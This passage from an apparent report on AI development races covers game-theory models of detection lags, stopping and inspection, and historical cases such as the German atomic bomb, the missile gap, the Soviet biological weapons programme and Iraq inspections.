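3. The rival speeds up immediately, but its own faster work doesn't reach the market until another L has passed.
4. From then on both firms advance at the same speed, and the one that cheated keeps a lead of (1 − g)L.

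Fudenberg and Koh give a formula for what this is worth to the cheating firm, counting from the moment its faster work comes out. With a constant hazard and a discount rate r of 3, it simplifies to

B(L) = (1 − w)/(1.5 + λ) + w/(2 + λ), where w = e^(−(1.5 + λ)L).

The first fraction is based on the value of racing against a rival that never responds, and the second on the value of a mutual race from the start. A longer lag shifts weight from the second to the first. Pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4, so it remains stable as long as B(L) is no higher than 0.4.

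| Hazard | Value of racing if the rival responds at once | Value of racing if it never responds | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.444 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.334 | 0.402 | 1.50 |

The figures in the table are calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formula, and they do not report these figures themselves. At a hazard of 0.75, a firm that cheated for the longest tolerable lag would gain a lead of 0.13 units of capability, enough to raise its profits by about 30%. At a hazard of 0.9, its profits would rise by 84%. Firms can tolerate longer lags when the technology is more dangerous because a race harms the cheating firm more.

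The length of the lag determines which game the two sides are playing. If the rival responds at once, neither side can race alone, so the choice is between mutual restraint and a mutual race. If the lag is long enough, racing alone becomes possible and better than mutual restraint, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A state that knows the lag is this long can also work out that its rival would gain by cheating, so it has reason to raise q before seeing anything suspicious.

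The time units have no fixed length. If a discount rate of 3 per unit corresponds to 30% a year, a unit is ten years. A hazard of 0.75 is then 7.5% a year, and the longest tolerable lag at that hazard is about 2.7 years. Doubling all the rates would halve the tolerable lag, so a faster-moving technology requires faster detection, other things being equal.

A short lag makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because a mutual race remains an equilibrium however short the lag is. Where pacing survives in the middle region, it also relies on the threat to race forever after any breach. Both firms would rather forgive a breach than carry out that threat, a weakness Barrett also identified in environmental agreements. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the AI testing organisation METR, monitor work inside the laboratories.

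### Doubts about whether a rival will stop

A state may also hesitate to slow down because it fears that its rival won't notice or won't follow. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that race at full speed until they choose to stop for good. In the model, only the more advanced firm's progress creates danger, and the danger ends when both have stopped.

If each firm can see instantly when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would want to stop if its rival had. Each knows that if it stops there, the other will see this and stop too. If news of a stop arrives after a random delay, the firm that stops first loses ground, and the danger continues until its rival finds out.

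In a version of the model where conditions stay constant, racing forever is an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than (λ − α + β)/(rα). With Fudenberg and Koh's example values (r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25), this threshold is 15 time units. If the average delay is shorter, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. The threshold again rises with the hazard, but it falls if firms are more impatient.

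Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm might be a type that never stops. If a firm isn't confident enough that its rival is rational, every equilibrium is an endless race that ends in disaster. With more confidence, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. With still more confidence, a firm would gain by stopping first even if it didn't know what its rival would do, and an endless race between two rational firms becomes less likely.

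Better detection does not always help in this version. Two rational firms might plan to stop at the same moment, but if news arrives quickly, each has a reason to keep going until it has confirmation that the other has stopped. If both do this, neither stops. In the example, a firm that gives its rival only an 8% chance of being rational can be willing to stop together with its rival when the average delay is longer than about 2.3 units. It never stops when the delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 units. With an even shorter delay, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

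Such a small chance can be enough only because the technology in the example is extremely dangerous. A safe stop by both firms is worth 10, while racing forever is worth about 1.2. We can learn little from these numbers about how much real governments need to trust each other, but the result is a reason to doubt that every small improvement in monitoring makes restraint easier.

### When knowing less is safer

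Ignorance can reduce the danger in some models, including Armstrong and colleagues' model of competing teams, in which the best performer always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) applies a similar model to two states but lets luck affect who wins.

Each state trades safety for performance, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster. A number m, called decisiveness, measures how reliably better performance leads to victory. If one state outperforms the other by k, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−mk)).

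If two equally capable states both choose complete safety, and each thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. The table shows what happens if one cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.47 |
| 6 | 65% | 0.58 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.89 |

When decisiveness is at its lowest, cutting corners isn't worth the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness is low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and rises as that becomes clearer.

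They compare the same three levels of knowledge as Armstrong and colleagues, and also find that states are never in more danger when they know nobody's capability, including their own, than when they know only their own.

Making all capabilities public leads states that turn out to be far apart to compete less, but it leads states that turn out to be close to cut safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot an example with high enmity between the states, in which public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. When luck matters a lot, even closely matched states gain little by cutting safety, so the calming effect of public knowledge is larger.

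The models disagree mostly because different things are hidden and because only some of them let a state respond to what it learns.

| Model | What is hidden | Can a state respond after learning more? | Effect of more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baliga and Sjöström | Motives | Yes, if the governments talk before they choose | Can prevent a race |
| Fudenberg and Koh, on deployment lags | Recent development | Yes, by racing | Makes restraint easier in the middle region |
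| Fudenberg and Koh, on stopping | Whether the rival has stopped, and whether it ever would | Yes, by stopping | Can first hurt and then help |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Capabilities | Only when choosing its one level of safety | Depends on decisiveness |

The states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, like the teams in Armstrong's, have no agreement to enforce, so information can only help them compete. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, states can change course when they learn something, and in the deployment model the prospect of being caught deters cheating.

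Another difference is that the states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, even when uncertain, know the true range of capabilities and how likely each one is, so they don't systematically exaggerate the threat. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into performance, making the race more dangerous than if it had known the truth. Intelligence agencies that worry more about missing a threat than raising a false alarm could easily produce such overestimates.

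Evidence that a rival is keeping its promises removes a reason to race, but evidence of how far along its programme is can create one if the two sides are nearly level. It may therefore be useful to separate the two. An agreement could in principle let inspectors confirm that both states are within a limit without revealing how far below it each is.

### Hiding progress or exaggerating it

States also influence what their rivals believe. A state that is ahead might hide its lead, because rivals that take longer to detect it also take longer to respond. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that just showing that a technology works can draw in competitors. They also describe earlier work on arming before negotiations, in which Andrew Kydd found that states seen as weak tend to arm in private to get a better bargain. Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori found that states may prefer to keep their capabilities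 private even when this makes war more likely.

Secrecy creates a problem even for states that have nothing to hide, because a rival cannot tell a government with no programme from one with a well-hidden programme. The innocent government cannot prove its innocence by showing the rival an empty building, because the rival may suspect that the programme is elsewhere.

A state may instead want to demonstrate its progress if it is far enough ahead to discourage others from competing. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of the early 1950s partly in this way. A state with a small lead, or none, might be tempted to pretend to have a large one for the same reason.

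The belief threshold shows why boasting is risky. Suppose the rival puts the chance that the state is racing at 20%, and a boast raises that estimate to 60%. If the rival thinks the gap is too wide for a crash programme to do much good (b = 0.5), its threshold is 67% and it continues to hold back. If it thinks it could still catch up (b = 2), its threshold is 33% and it starts to race. The boast must therefore convince the rival that it is too far behind to catch up. A rival that believes only half of the boast may conclude that it is behind but close enough for a crash programme to be worthwhile.

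Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Nikita Khrushchev's exaggerated claims about Soviet missiles in the 1950s, after which the United States built its own missiles faster. Their explanation is that the Americans believed they were behind but had no public proof of how far. This is plausible, but the case does not test their model because they chose it as an illustration.

A leader could also share some of its discoveries. In Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), a state that is behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and the leader gives it other technical knowledge in return. Cash payments would not always work, because a leader that was far enough ahead would have no reason to keep paying. Shared knowledge keeps the other state close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word.

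Stafford and Trager find that such a bargain can hold even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly. But when the rewards for coming first are high, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. The leader therefore needs to know roughly how far behind its rival is, and a rival with a hidden programme has a reason to mislead the leader about this.

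## Arms races in which secret programmes mattered

Governments have had to act on suspicions like these about real weapons. In a few cases, historians can now compare what officials believed with what their rivals were doing.

| Case | What one side hid | What the other believed | What it did | What turned out to be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb, 1939–1945 | The aims and scale of its uranium research | Germany might get the bomb first | The United States built one, with British help | Germany never made a serious attempt |
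| Missile gap, 1957–1961 | How few long-range missiles the Soviet Union had | It would soon have hundreds | The United States expanded its own missile forces | It had a handful |
| Soviet biological weapons, from about 1971 | Very little, since the United States had announced the end of its programme | Many Soviet officials thought the American programme continued in secret | The Soviet Union greatly expanded its own | The American programme had ended |
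| American renunciation, 1969 | A Soviet biological weapons programme | American officials knew little about it | The United States gave up its own | The Soviet programme existed, and soon grew |

In three of these cases, a state built up its weapons while it suspected a rival of doing the same. The secrecy claim predicts this, but states can want weapons for other reasons. We also need to know whether the state would have built fewer weapons, or built them later, if it had known what its rival was doing.

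### The German atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and when war broke out the German army took charge of a group of scientists studying it. Physicists who had fled Europe for Britain and the United States feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt of the danger. Roosevelt approved a serious programme in October 1941, and the Manhattan Project formally began in August 1942.

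American fear peaked around then. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the Americans planned to have any. He had no intelligence about German work, and assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew and might have started earlier. The warning helped his case for speeding up his own research, although he seems to have believed it.

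Even a small chance of a German bomb could justify a crash programme. In the threshold formula a/(a + b), b is the loss a state avoids by racing if its rival has a programme. Here b was enormous, because hardly anyone could imagine a worse outcome than Hitler having the only atomic bombs.

*How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) argues that Germany never started a bomb programme, so it is misleading to say that one failed. It cites an estimate that Germany spent 10 million marks on nuclear research during the war, compared with $2 billion for the Manhattan Project. No German physicist wrote anything like the 1940 memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, which explained how a uranium bomb could work. By early 1942 the army was handing the research back to a civilian council because it did not expect results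 in time to affect the war. The historian Mark Walker, whose account the paper disputes, thinks the German scientists did as much as they could with the resources they had, but he agrees that the German state never made the industrial effort a bomb required.

The Allies were therefore wrong about what Germany was doing, but their fear had some basis. Popp and colleagues think that Germany might have had a few plutonium bombs in 1944 if it had begun a coordinated project by about mid-1940, though they rate its chances as low.

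Some of the evidence about German work was public. German physicists, including several a bomb project would have needed, kept publishing on other subjects throughout the war. Peierls went through their journals for the British and found no sign of a crash programme. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, reported on a newly published German paper which suggested that the physicists who wrote it were far behind. But he added that the Germans might be feigning ignorance.

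British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that the German project was probably not serious. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not treat this conclusion as final while there was a real possibility that it was wrong. His caution was reasonable, since failing to find a serious programme did not prove that there wasn't one. But it is hard to see what evidence would have satisfied him while Germany was still fighting.

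### Why the work continued

The project kept growing as fear of Germany faded, which suggests that this fear was not its only motive. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a few members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was describing the race in the past tense, yet the project's workforce peaked at about 125,000 in the middle of that year, according to Popp and colleagues.

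The Allies had also sent a scientific intelligence team, the Alsos mission, into Europe behind their advancing armies. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, later wrote that documents found in Strasbourg in November 1944 were irrefutable evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes him as saying that this was eight months before the first American test. Groves wanted more proof, and got it when the Allies captured the German scientists and their materials in the spring of 1945. Germany surrendered in May, and the United States tested its first bomb in July.

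By then the project had other purposes. The war with Japan was still going on, and as early as May 1943 the committee overseeing the project had discussed dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, recalled Groves saying in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat wrote this down four decades later, so the wording may not be exact.

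Officials also had money and reputations to protect. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the government's war mobilisation office, warned Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion and that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project failed. Popp and colleagues say the project had immense momentum. Stopping in late 1944 would have saved only part of the cost, and the money already spent would not have produced a bomb.

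The threshold's *a* had become negative, because the United States now expected to gain from finishing the bomb even if Germany had no programme. Learning the truth about Germany could therefore no longer change the US decision to finish it. Rotblat left at the end of 1944 because of what he had learned, but almost none of his colleagues followed him.

Fear of a hidden programme therefore explains the project's start much better than its completion. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) suggests that the fear may have brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. Nobody can test this, and a decade may be too long, since several countries understood the basic physics by 1941. But without the fear, the weapons could plausibly have arrived some years later, because the early push came largely from frightened scientists and a peacetime government might not have spent so much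 on a weapon that might not work.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies then had to estimate how many of these missiles the Soviet Union would build.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM forces |
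|---|---|
| December 1957 | Could reach 500 missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | Would probably reach 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in operation |

These figures appear in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), a declassified file containing a 1968 review by CIA official Howard Stoertz. Analysts later lowered even the last estimate. Belfield, drawing on the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, says the Soviet Union had four missiles, all at a single site. The United States had about 40.

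The analysts knew a lot about the missile itself because they could monitor the Soviet test range, but they had very little evidence about how many missiles the Soviet Union was producing or where it was putting them. Stoertz writes that they decided not to treat this lack of evidence as proof that there were no missiles. That was sensible, since an intelligence service that would miss most missile sites learns little from failing to find one. They still needed a number, so they based one on what they thought Soviet factories could produce and Soviet leaders would want. In February 1961, the CIA's chief estimator, Sherman Kent, drafted a note admitting that his office would have preferred to give no figures. He thought it had to give them because the ICBM was the one threat the country could not answer.

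According to Stoertz, American intelligence later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of their first, cumbersome missiles and to concentrate on a better design. The Americans took about three years to find this out. In the models discussed earlier, a detection lag mostly gives a state time to cheat, but here it hid a state's restraint, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. The Soviet Union lengthened the lag by boasting of missiles it did not have.

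Satellites helped to correct the mistake. The first American spy satellite made its first successful flight in August 1960, according to the CIA's history *CORONA*. An internal CIA essay (1975) says that photographs, intercepted communications and clandestine sources together closed the information gap in late 1961.

### Did the gap cause the build-up?

President Eisenhower sped up several missile programmes after Sputnik but resisted calls for a much larger effort. John F. Kennedy made the supposed missile gap an issue in the 1960 election. In February 1961 his Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, told reporters that he had found no sign of it. Yet in March Kennedy asked Congress for ten more submarines armed with Polaris missiles, bringing the total to 29, and for enough factory capacity to double production of the Minuteman ICBM. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minutemen and 41 missile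 submarines. Most of this build-up took place after US estimates of Soviet missile numbers had fallen sharply.

This seems to count heavily against the secrecy claim, but McNamara's later explanation partly supports it. In a San Francisco speech in September 1967, he said that the Soviet Union had few missiles in 1961 but could have built many more, and the United States had to hedge against that possibility. With better information about Soviet plans, he said, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal. Satellite photographs in 1961 could show how many missile sites existed, but not what Soviet leaders intended to build by 1965.

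McNamara had reasons to present the build-up as prudence, and there is good evidence of other pressures. David Halberstam reported in *The Best and the Brightest* (1972) that White House advisers thought 450 Minutemen would be enough. When Kennedy asked McNamara why he wanted 950, McNamara replied that it was the smallest number he could take to Congress without getting murdered. The Air Force wanted far more. It had also often dissented from the intelligence estimates as too low, while the Army, which had less to gain from a large ICBM force, often thought they were too high. Each service tended to believe what suited its budget, though this doesn't prove that either was insincere.

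Stoertz argues that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. He blames the shock of Soviet successes in 1957 and the way politicians compared projected Soviet forces with planned American ones. As a CIA official, he had some interest in spreading the blame. The CIA's introduction to the documents it later released, *What was the Missile Gap?*, similarly calls the estimates reasonable but wrong.

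The mistaken estimates probably made the build-up start sooner and helped win support for it. They do not explain its final size very well. By the time that was decided, Congress, the Air Force and uncertainty about future Soviet forces all seem to have mattered more.

Correcting the mistake in public also had effects. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, gave a speech that made clear the United States knew it was ahead. Belfield suggests that the speech humiliated Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, and may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. This is plausible, since putting missiles in Cuba was a quick way to make up for the Soviet shortage of ICBMs. Belfield also treats the largest nuclear test in history, nine days after the speech, as part of the Soviet response, but Khrushchev had announced it before Gilpatric spoke.

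### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. The United States announced in November 1969 that it would give up its own, and destroyed its stocks over the next few years. In April 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. The convention has no inspection system, partly because American officials thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept one (Cross 2021).

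By then the Soviet leadership had already decided to expand its programme. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, places the decision at the end of 1971. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, says only that it came between 1969 and 1971. The new programme used genetic engineering to make microbes more useful as weapons. It eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, including standby factories that could together have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

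Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote a history of the programme together, so they are not independent sources. Soviet documents from the time of the decision remain classified, and most of their informants were scientists who took no part in the decision.

There is good evidence that many people inside the programme believed the United States was cheating. Zilinskas reports that all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed had attended KGB briefings where they were told so, though some found the briefings crude. When a Soviet delegation visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, its leader complained that the visit was superficial. Officials could also point to American publications, such as a 1970 article in a US Army journal on "ethnic weapons", which would exploit genetic differences between populations. Such an article in a Soviet military journal would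 almost always have had official approval, so Soviet readers may have assumed the American one did too.

The United States also encouraged the belief. From 1965 the FBI and the Army ran a deception campaign to mislead Soviet scientists about American chemical and biological research. According to Leitenberg, they continued the campaign after November 1969, using a double agent to tell the Soviets that a secret offensive programme had survived Nixon's decision. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

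Historians disagree about how much the deception mattered. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been too clever. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, summarising the joint history, says the deception may have reinforced an existing belief that the American programme had never ended. Leitenberg interviewed former officials and scientists and concluded that it did not affect the decision to violate the convention. He adds that he found no mention of it in the Central Committee papers he obtained, but those date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about 1971. Both views could be right, since false messages can strengthen a suspicion without changing a decision.

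Senior Soviet leaders may have known that the American programme had ended. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of the intelligence services must have seen evidence of this but may not have passed it on. Leitenberg notes that Soviet intelligence never located the supposed American programme between 1971 and 1992.

### Who wanted a larger programme

Zilinskas attributes the expansion largely to two men. One was Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up, and reportedly said the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten medicines but would fully support one weapon. Zilinskas is not sure the quotation is authentic. Several of his informants said Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons.

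The other was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military side. In the late 1960s some commanders thought biological weapons were useless in a nuclear age and considered closing his programme. News that the Americans had ended their own programme could have strengthened the commanders' case. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably argued that the Americans had only moved the work to companies and universities.

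The General Staff had its own reasons to listen, since it believed the United States was ahead in military power overall and was preparing for a possible war with China after border clashes in 1969. The Politburo left most decisions about weapons to the military, so nobody with a different interest was likely to check the claims.

These explanations are alternatives to fear of a secret American programme, but they still partly depend on that fear. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov may have wanted a larger programme for their own reasons, but claiming that the Americans had a secret one helped their case only because the people they had to persuade found the claim believable. Suspicion of a rival can therefore speed up a weapons programme even if the officials promoting the programme do not share that suspicion.

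The programme's later history suggests that it could continue without suspicion of an American one. By Leitenberg's count, British and American officials raised it with the Soviet leadership as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without getting it closed. In December 1991 a Soviet team that included Ken Alibek, a senior manager in the programme, inspected several American sites. Alibek wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed an American programme existed until he saw the sites. By his account, his superiors still wanted a report saying that it did. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin promised to shut down the Soviet programme, but he left the officers who ran it in place.

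### Why the United States gave up its biological weapons

When President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, he had no assurance that the Soviet Union would do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention did not yet exist, and American intelligence knew little about what the Soviet Union was making. His decision suggests that suspicion and secrecy alone are not enough to cause an arms race.

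Nixon's advisers had spent about six months reviewing the US biological weapons programme. Jonathan Tucker reconstructed their reasoning from declassified papers in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002). Biological weapons took days to make people ill, and their effects depended on the weather, so commanders could not rely on them in battle. They also added little to deterrence because the United States had nuclear weapons. William Safire, Nixon's speechwriter, recalled Nixon saying he would respond with nuclear weapons if anybody used germs against the country.

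The advisers also worried that an American programme that proved biological weapons worked might help poorer states more than it helped the United States, because the weapons were cheap compared with nuclear ones. The Soviet case suggests this concern was reasonable. Leitenberg finds that nearly every line of research in the later Soviet programme had a forerunner in the American one, and that the Pentagon had carelessly published technical details of its biological munitions.

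Nixon also had domestic political reasons to give up biological weapons. Critics were attacking the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an Army test site in Utah after a nerve gas trial. Nixon could please these critics by giving up a weapon that had few powerful defenders. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep it, but Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, did not. Nobody in Washington had both the motive and the influence that Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had in Moscow.

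The presidential order, National Security Decision Memorandum 35, still allowed research for defence, including work on offensive techniques where this was needed to design protection. This exception was prudent, but it meant that some of the remaining American work would look suspicious to an outsider.

In the threshold formula, b was close to zero because American biological weapons would not have protected anyone from any Soviet ones. The threshold was therefore close to one, and even strong suspicion would not have justified a race. The third premise of the secrecy claim, that a state believes working faster itself would reduce the harm, did not hold.

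Nixon made a different choice about chemical weapons on the same day. He promised not to use lethal ones first, but kept a stockpile for retaliation. The rival was again the Soviet Union, and it was at least as secretive. The difference was that American commanders thought chemical weapons would be useful on a battlefield in Europe, and believed the Soviet Union was well prepared to use them. The United States stopped making new ones in 1969 but started again in 1987, citing Soviet capabilities. Zilinskas quotes a senior Soviet general, Andrian Danilevich, who said that the Soviet Union regarded chemical weapons as secondary and kept them only for retaliation, but felt obliged to match whatever the Americans had. If he was telling the truth, both sides kept large stocks mainly because the other did, which looks much like the security dilemma.

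American restraint over biological weapons also held when the United States strongly suspected the Soviet Union of cheating. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The following year the United States publicly questioned whether the Soviet Union was keeping the convention, and its suspicion was correct. It spent more on defensive research but did not restart its weapons programme. This is better evidence against a general claim about secrecy than Nixon's original decision in 1969, because he could still hope then that the Soviet Union had little to hide.

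States may not show the same restraint over other weapons. The United States gave up a weapon that its leaders did not think they needed, while keeping thousands of nuclear warheads. The case provides little evidence of what a state would do if it thought a rival's secret lead could be decisive.

### What a list of famous races leaves out

Counting well-known cases is a risky way to estimate how often secrecy leads to arms races. People remember the races because they were expensive and dangerous, but historians rarely write about a suspicion that an official recorded and then forgot.

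Suppose that governments suspected a rival of having a secret programme on 100 occasions and sped up their own work on 30 of them. If historians write about 90% of the races but only 10% of the other cases, their books will cover 27 races and 7 cases of restraint. A reader would conclude that suspicion leads to a race about 79% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. (The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

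We also cannot work out from Belfield's examples whether governments usually overestimate their rivals, because he chose his main cases as cautionary tales about mistaken races. He adds the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, when the United States expanded its bomber fleet to more than 2,500 aircraft while overestimating a Soviet force that had only 30 of its new long-range M-4s in 1956. But he also mentions underestimates, such as the American belief that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, when it took four years. He thinks that intelligence before the First World War may have been broadly right about rival battleships.

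Secrecy can prevent a race if it works well enough, and hidden programmes that cause no race are especially easy to overlook. The Manhattan Project was one of the largest secret programmes in history, but Popp and colleagues find that German intelligence apparently had no idea of its scale. Germany did not suspect that it was behind, so it did not speed up.

The Soviet Union knew about the Manhattan Project. Its spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, according to the essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. Yet David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes the wartime Soviet project as small. The German invasion had left few resources for anything else, and Stalin distrusted some of what his spies told him. Still, despite several years of secret reports, he ordered a crash programme only in August 1945, after the United States had shown the world that the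 bomb worked by destroying Hiroshima.

States can respond to a suspected programme with force as well as by racing. During the Second World War, the Allies sabotaged and bombed a plant in occupied Norway that supplied heavy water for German nuclear research. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, partly because they believed it was hiding weapons of mass destruction that it did not have. A list of arms races leaves out the Iraq war, even though suspicion of a secret programme helped cause it.

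The evidence is selective too. We know a lot about German nuclear research because the Allies captured the scientists and their reports, and about the Soviet biological weapons programme because some of its managers defected and the Soviet Union collapsed. Successful programmes in countries that still exist are harder to study.

A fairer test would start with suspicions of secret programmes instead of arms races. Researchers could collect every declassified American estimate that credited a rival with a hidden weapons programme, record how confident the analysts were, and check what the United States did over the next few years. This would include cases in which officials worried and then did nothing. But the results would mostly describe one rich, well-armed country, and a weaker state might react differently to the same fears.

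## Why inspection is hard to agree on and harder with many parties

Inspection might have corrected some of these mistakes. The Soviet Union could have let Americans count its missiles in 1958, and Iraq could have let inspectors go wherever they liked in the 1990s. Each would have shown that it was less dangerous than its rival feared. But the inspections would also have shown hostile powers how weak the Soviet Union was and where to find Iraq's leader.

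### Too little access and too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for why rivals don't agree to limit arms, is only part of the reason. Two rivals could usually negotiate the outcome that an arms race would bring them and save the money they would spend on the race. Inspectors with enough access to a state's territory would catch cheating almost at once, so neither side would have to trust the other. States could therefore remove much of the fear by admitting inspectors, but they usually refuse.

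They refuse, on this account, because inspectors looking for banned weapons also learn other things. A visit to a military base might show that it holds no banned missiles, but also how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. In their model, one state might arm secretly while another watches it, though they find similar results if both might arm. An agreement has to meet two requirements:

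- Inspectors must be likely enough to detect cheating that the state prefers to comply (the transparency requirement).
- They must not learn so much that the watching state would rather use the information, by attacking or building up its own forces, than keep the agreement (the security requirement).

An example with invented numbers shows how these can clash. Suppose the states are dividing benefits worth 1 per round, and both have a discount factor of 0.9, so the benefits are worth 10 in total. A conflict would leave the watching state with 5 and the other with 4, and destroy the remaining 1. If the other state acquired new weapons, a conflict would be worth 8 to it. Each secret attempt to acquire them reduces its payoff by 0.1 and has a 20% chance of success.

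1. An attempt brings the cheating state an expected gain of 0.9 × 0.2 × (8 − 4) − 0.1, or 0.62.
2. The watching state can reward compliance with at most the 1 unit that a conflict would destroy. The cheat loses this reward if its attempt succeeds, since its new weapons then become public knowledge. It also loses the reward if the attempt fails but inspectors detect it, which they do with probability τ. The expected loss is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ).
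3. The loss is at least as large as the gain if τ is 0.61 or more.
4. Each state must also do at least as well under the agreement as it could by abandoning it. Here, that is possible only if inspections raise the value of a conflict to the watching state by no more than 0.31.

The table assumes that the value of what inspectors learn rises in proportion to τ, and that one state's gain from this information in a conflict would equal the other's loss.

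| Military value of the information at full transparency | Lowest chance of detection that deters cheating | Highest chance of detection that is safe | Is an agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.4 | 68% | 78% | Yes |
| 0.8 | 76% | 39% | No |

The minimum rises down the table because what inspectors learn would leave the inspected state worse off in a conflict, so that state has more to gain from acquiring new weapons. Once the information is worth more than about 0.45, no level of inspection satisfies both states, even though an agreement would spare them the losses of a conflict.

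If the information revealed by inspections had no military value, the states could always agree, however tempting it was to cheat. This assumes that inspectors with enough access could detect any violation, so a state that cheated would gain nothing it could not have gained without the agreement. States can also agree without inspectors if spies and satellites alone give a high enough chance of detection.

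### Evidence from three rivalries

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but it continued to obstruct inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed them to protect himself. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security service that had concealed the weapons programmes was also responsible for his safety. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took his resistance as evidence that he had weapons to hide.

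Coe and Vaynman also claim that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. This claim is harder to accept, because Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 and let them into some palaces, but the United States invaded four months later. Inspections may have come too late to persuade the American government, or it may have wanted more than disarmament.

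Their evidence from the years between the world wars covers several kinds of weapon. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections because governments thought they could detect any large violation themselves. Armies and air forces were harder to watch, since a country could expand its army quickly with conscripts and could switch airliner factories to making bombers. France wanted inspections, but Britain refused because its stocks of some war materials had fallen dangerously low and it did not want other countries to find out.

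One of those countries was France, which Britain had promised to help if Germany attacked, under the Locarno treaty of 1925. Ministers feared that inspectors would show this promise to be worthless. Revealing a weakness can therefore cause trouble even if only allies learn of it, so adding friendly countries to an agreement does not make inspection safer.

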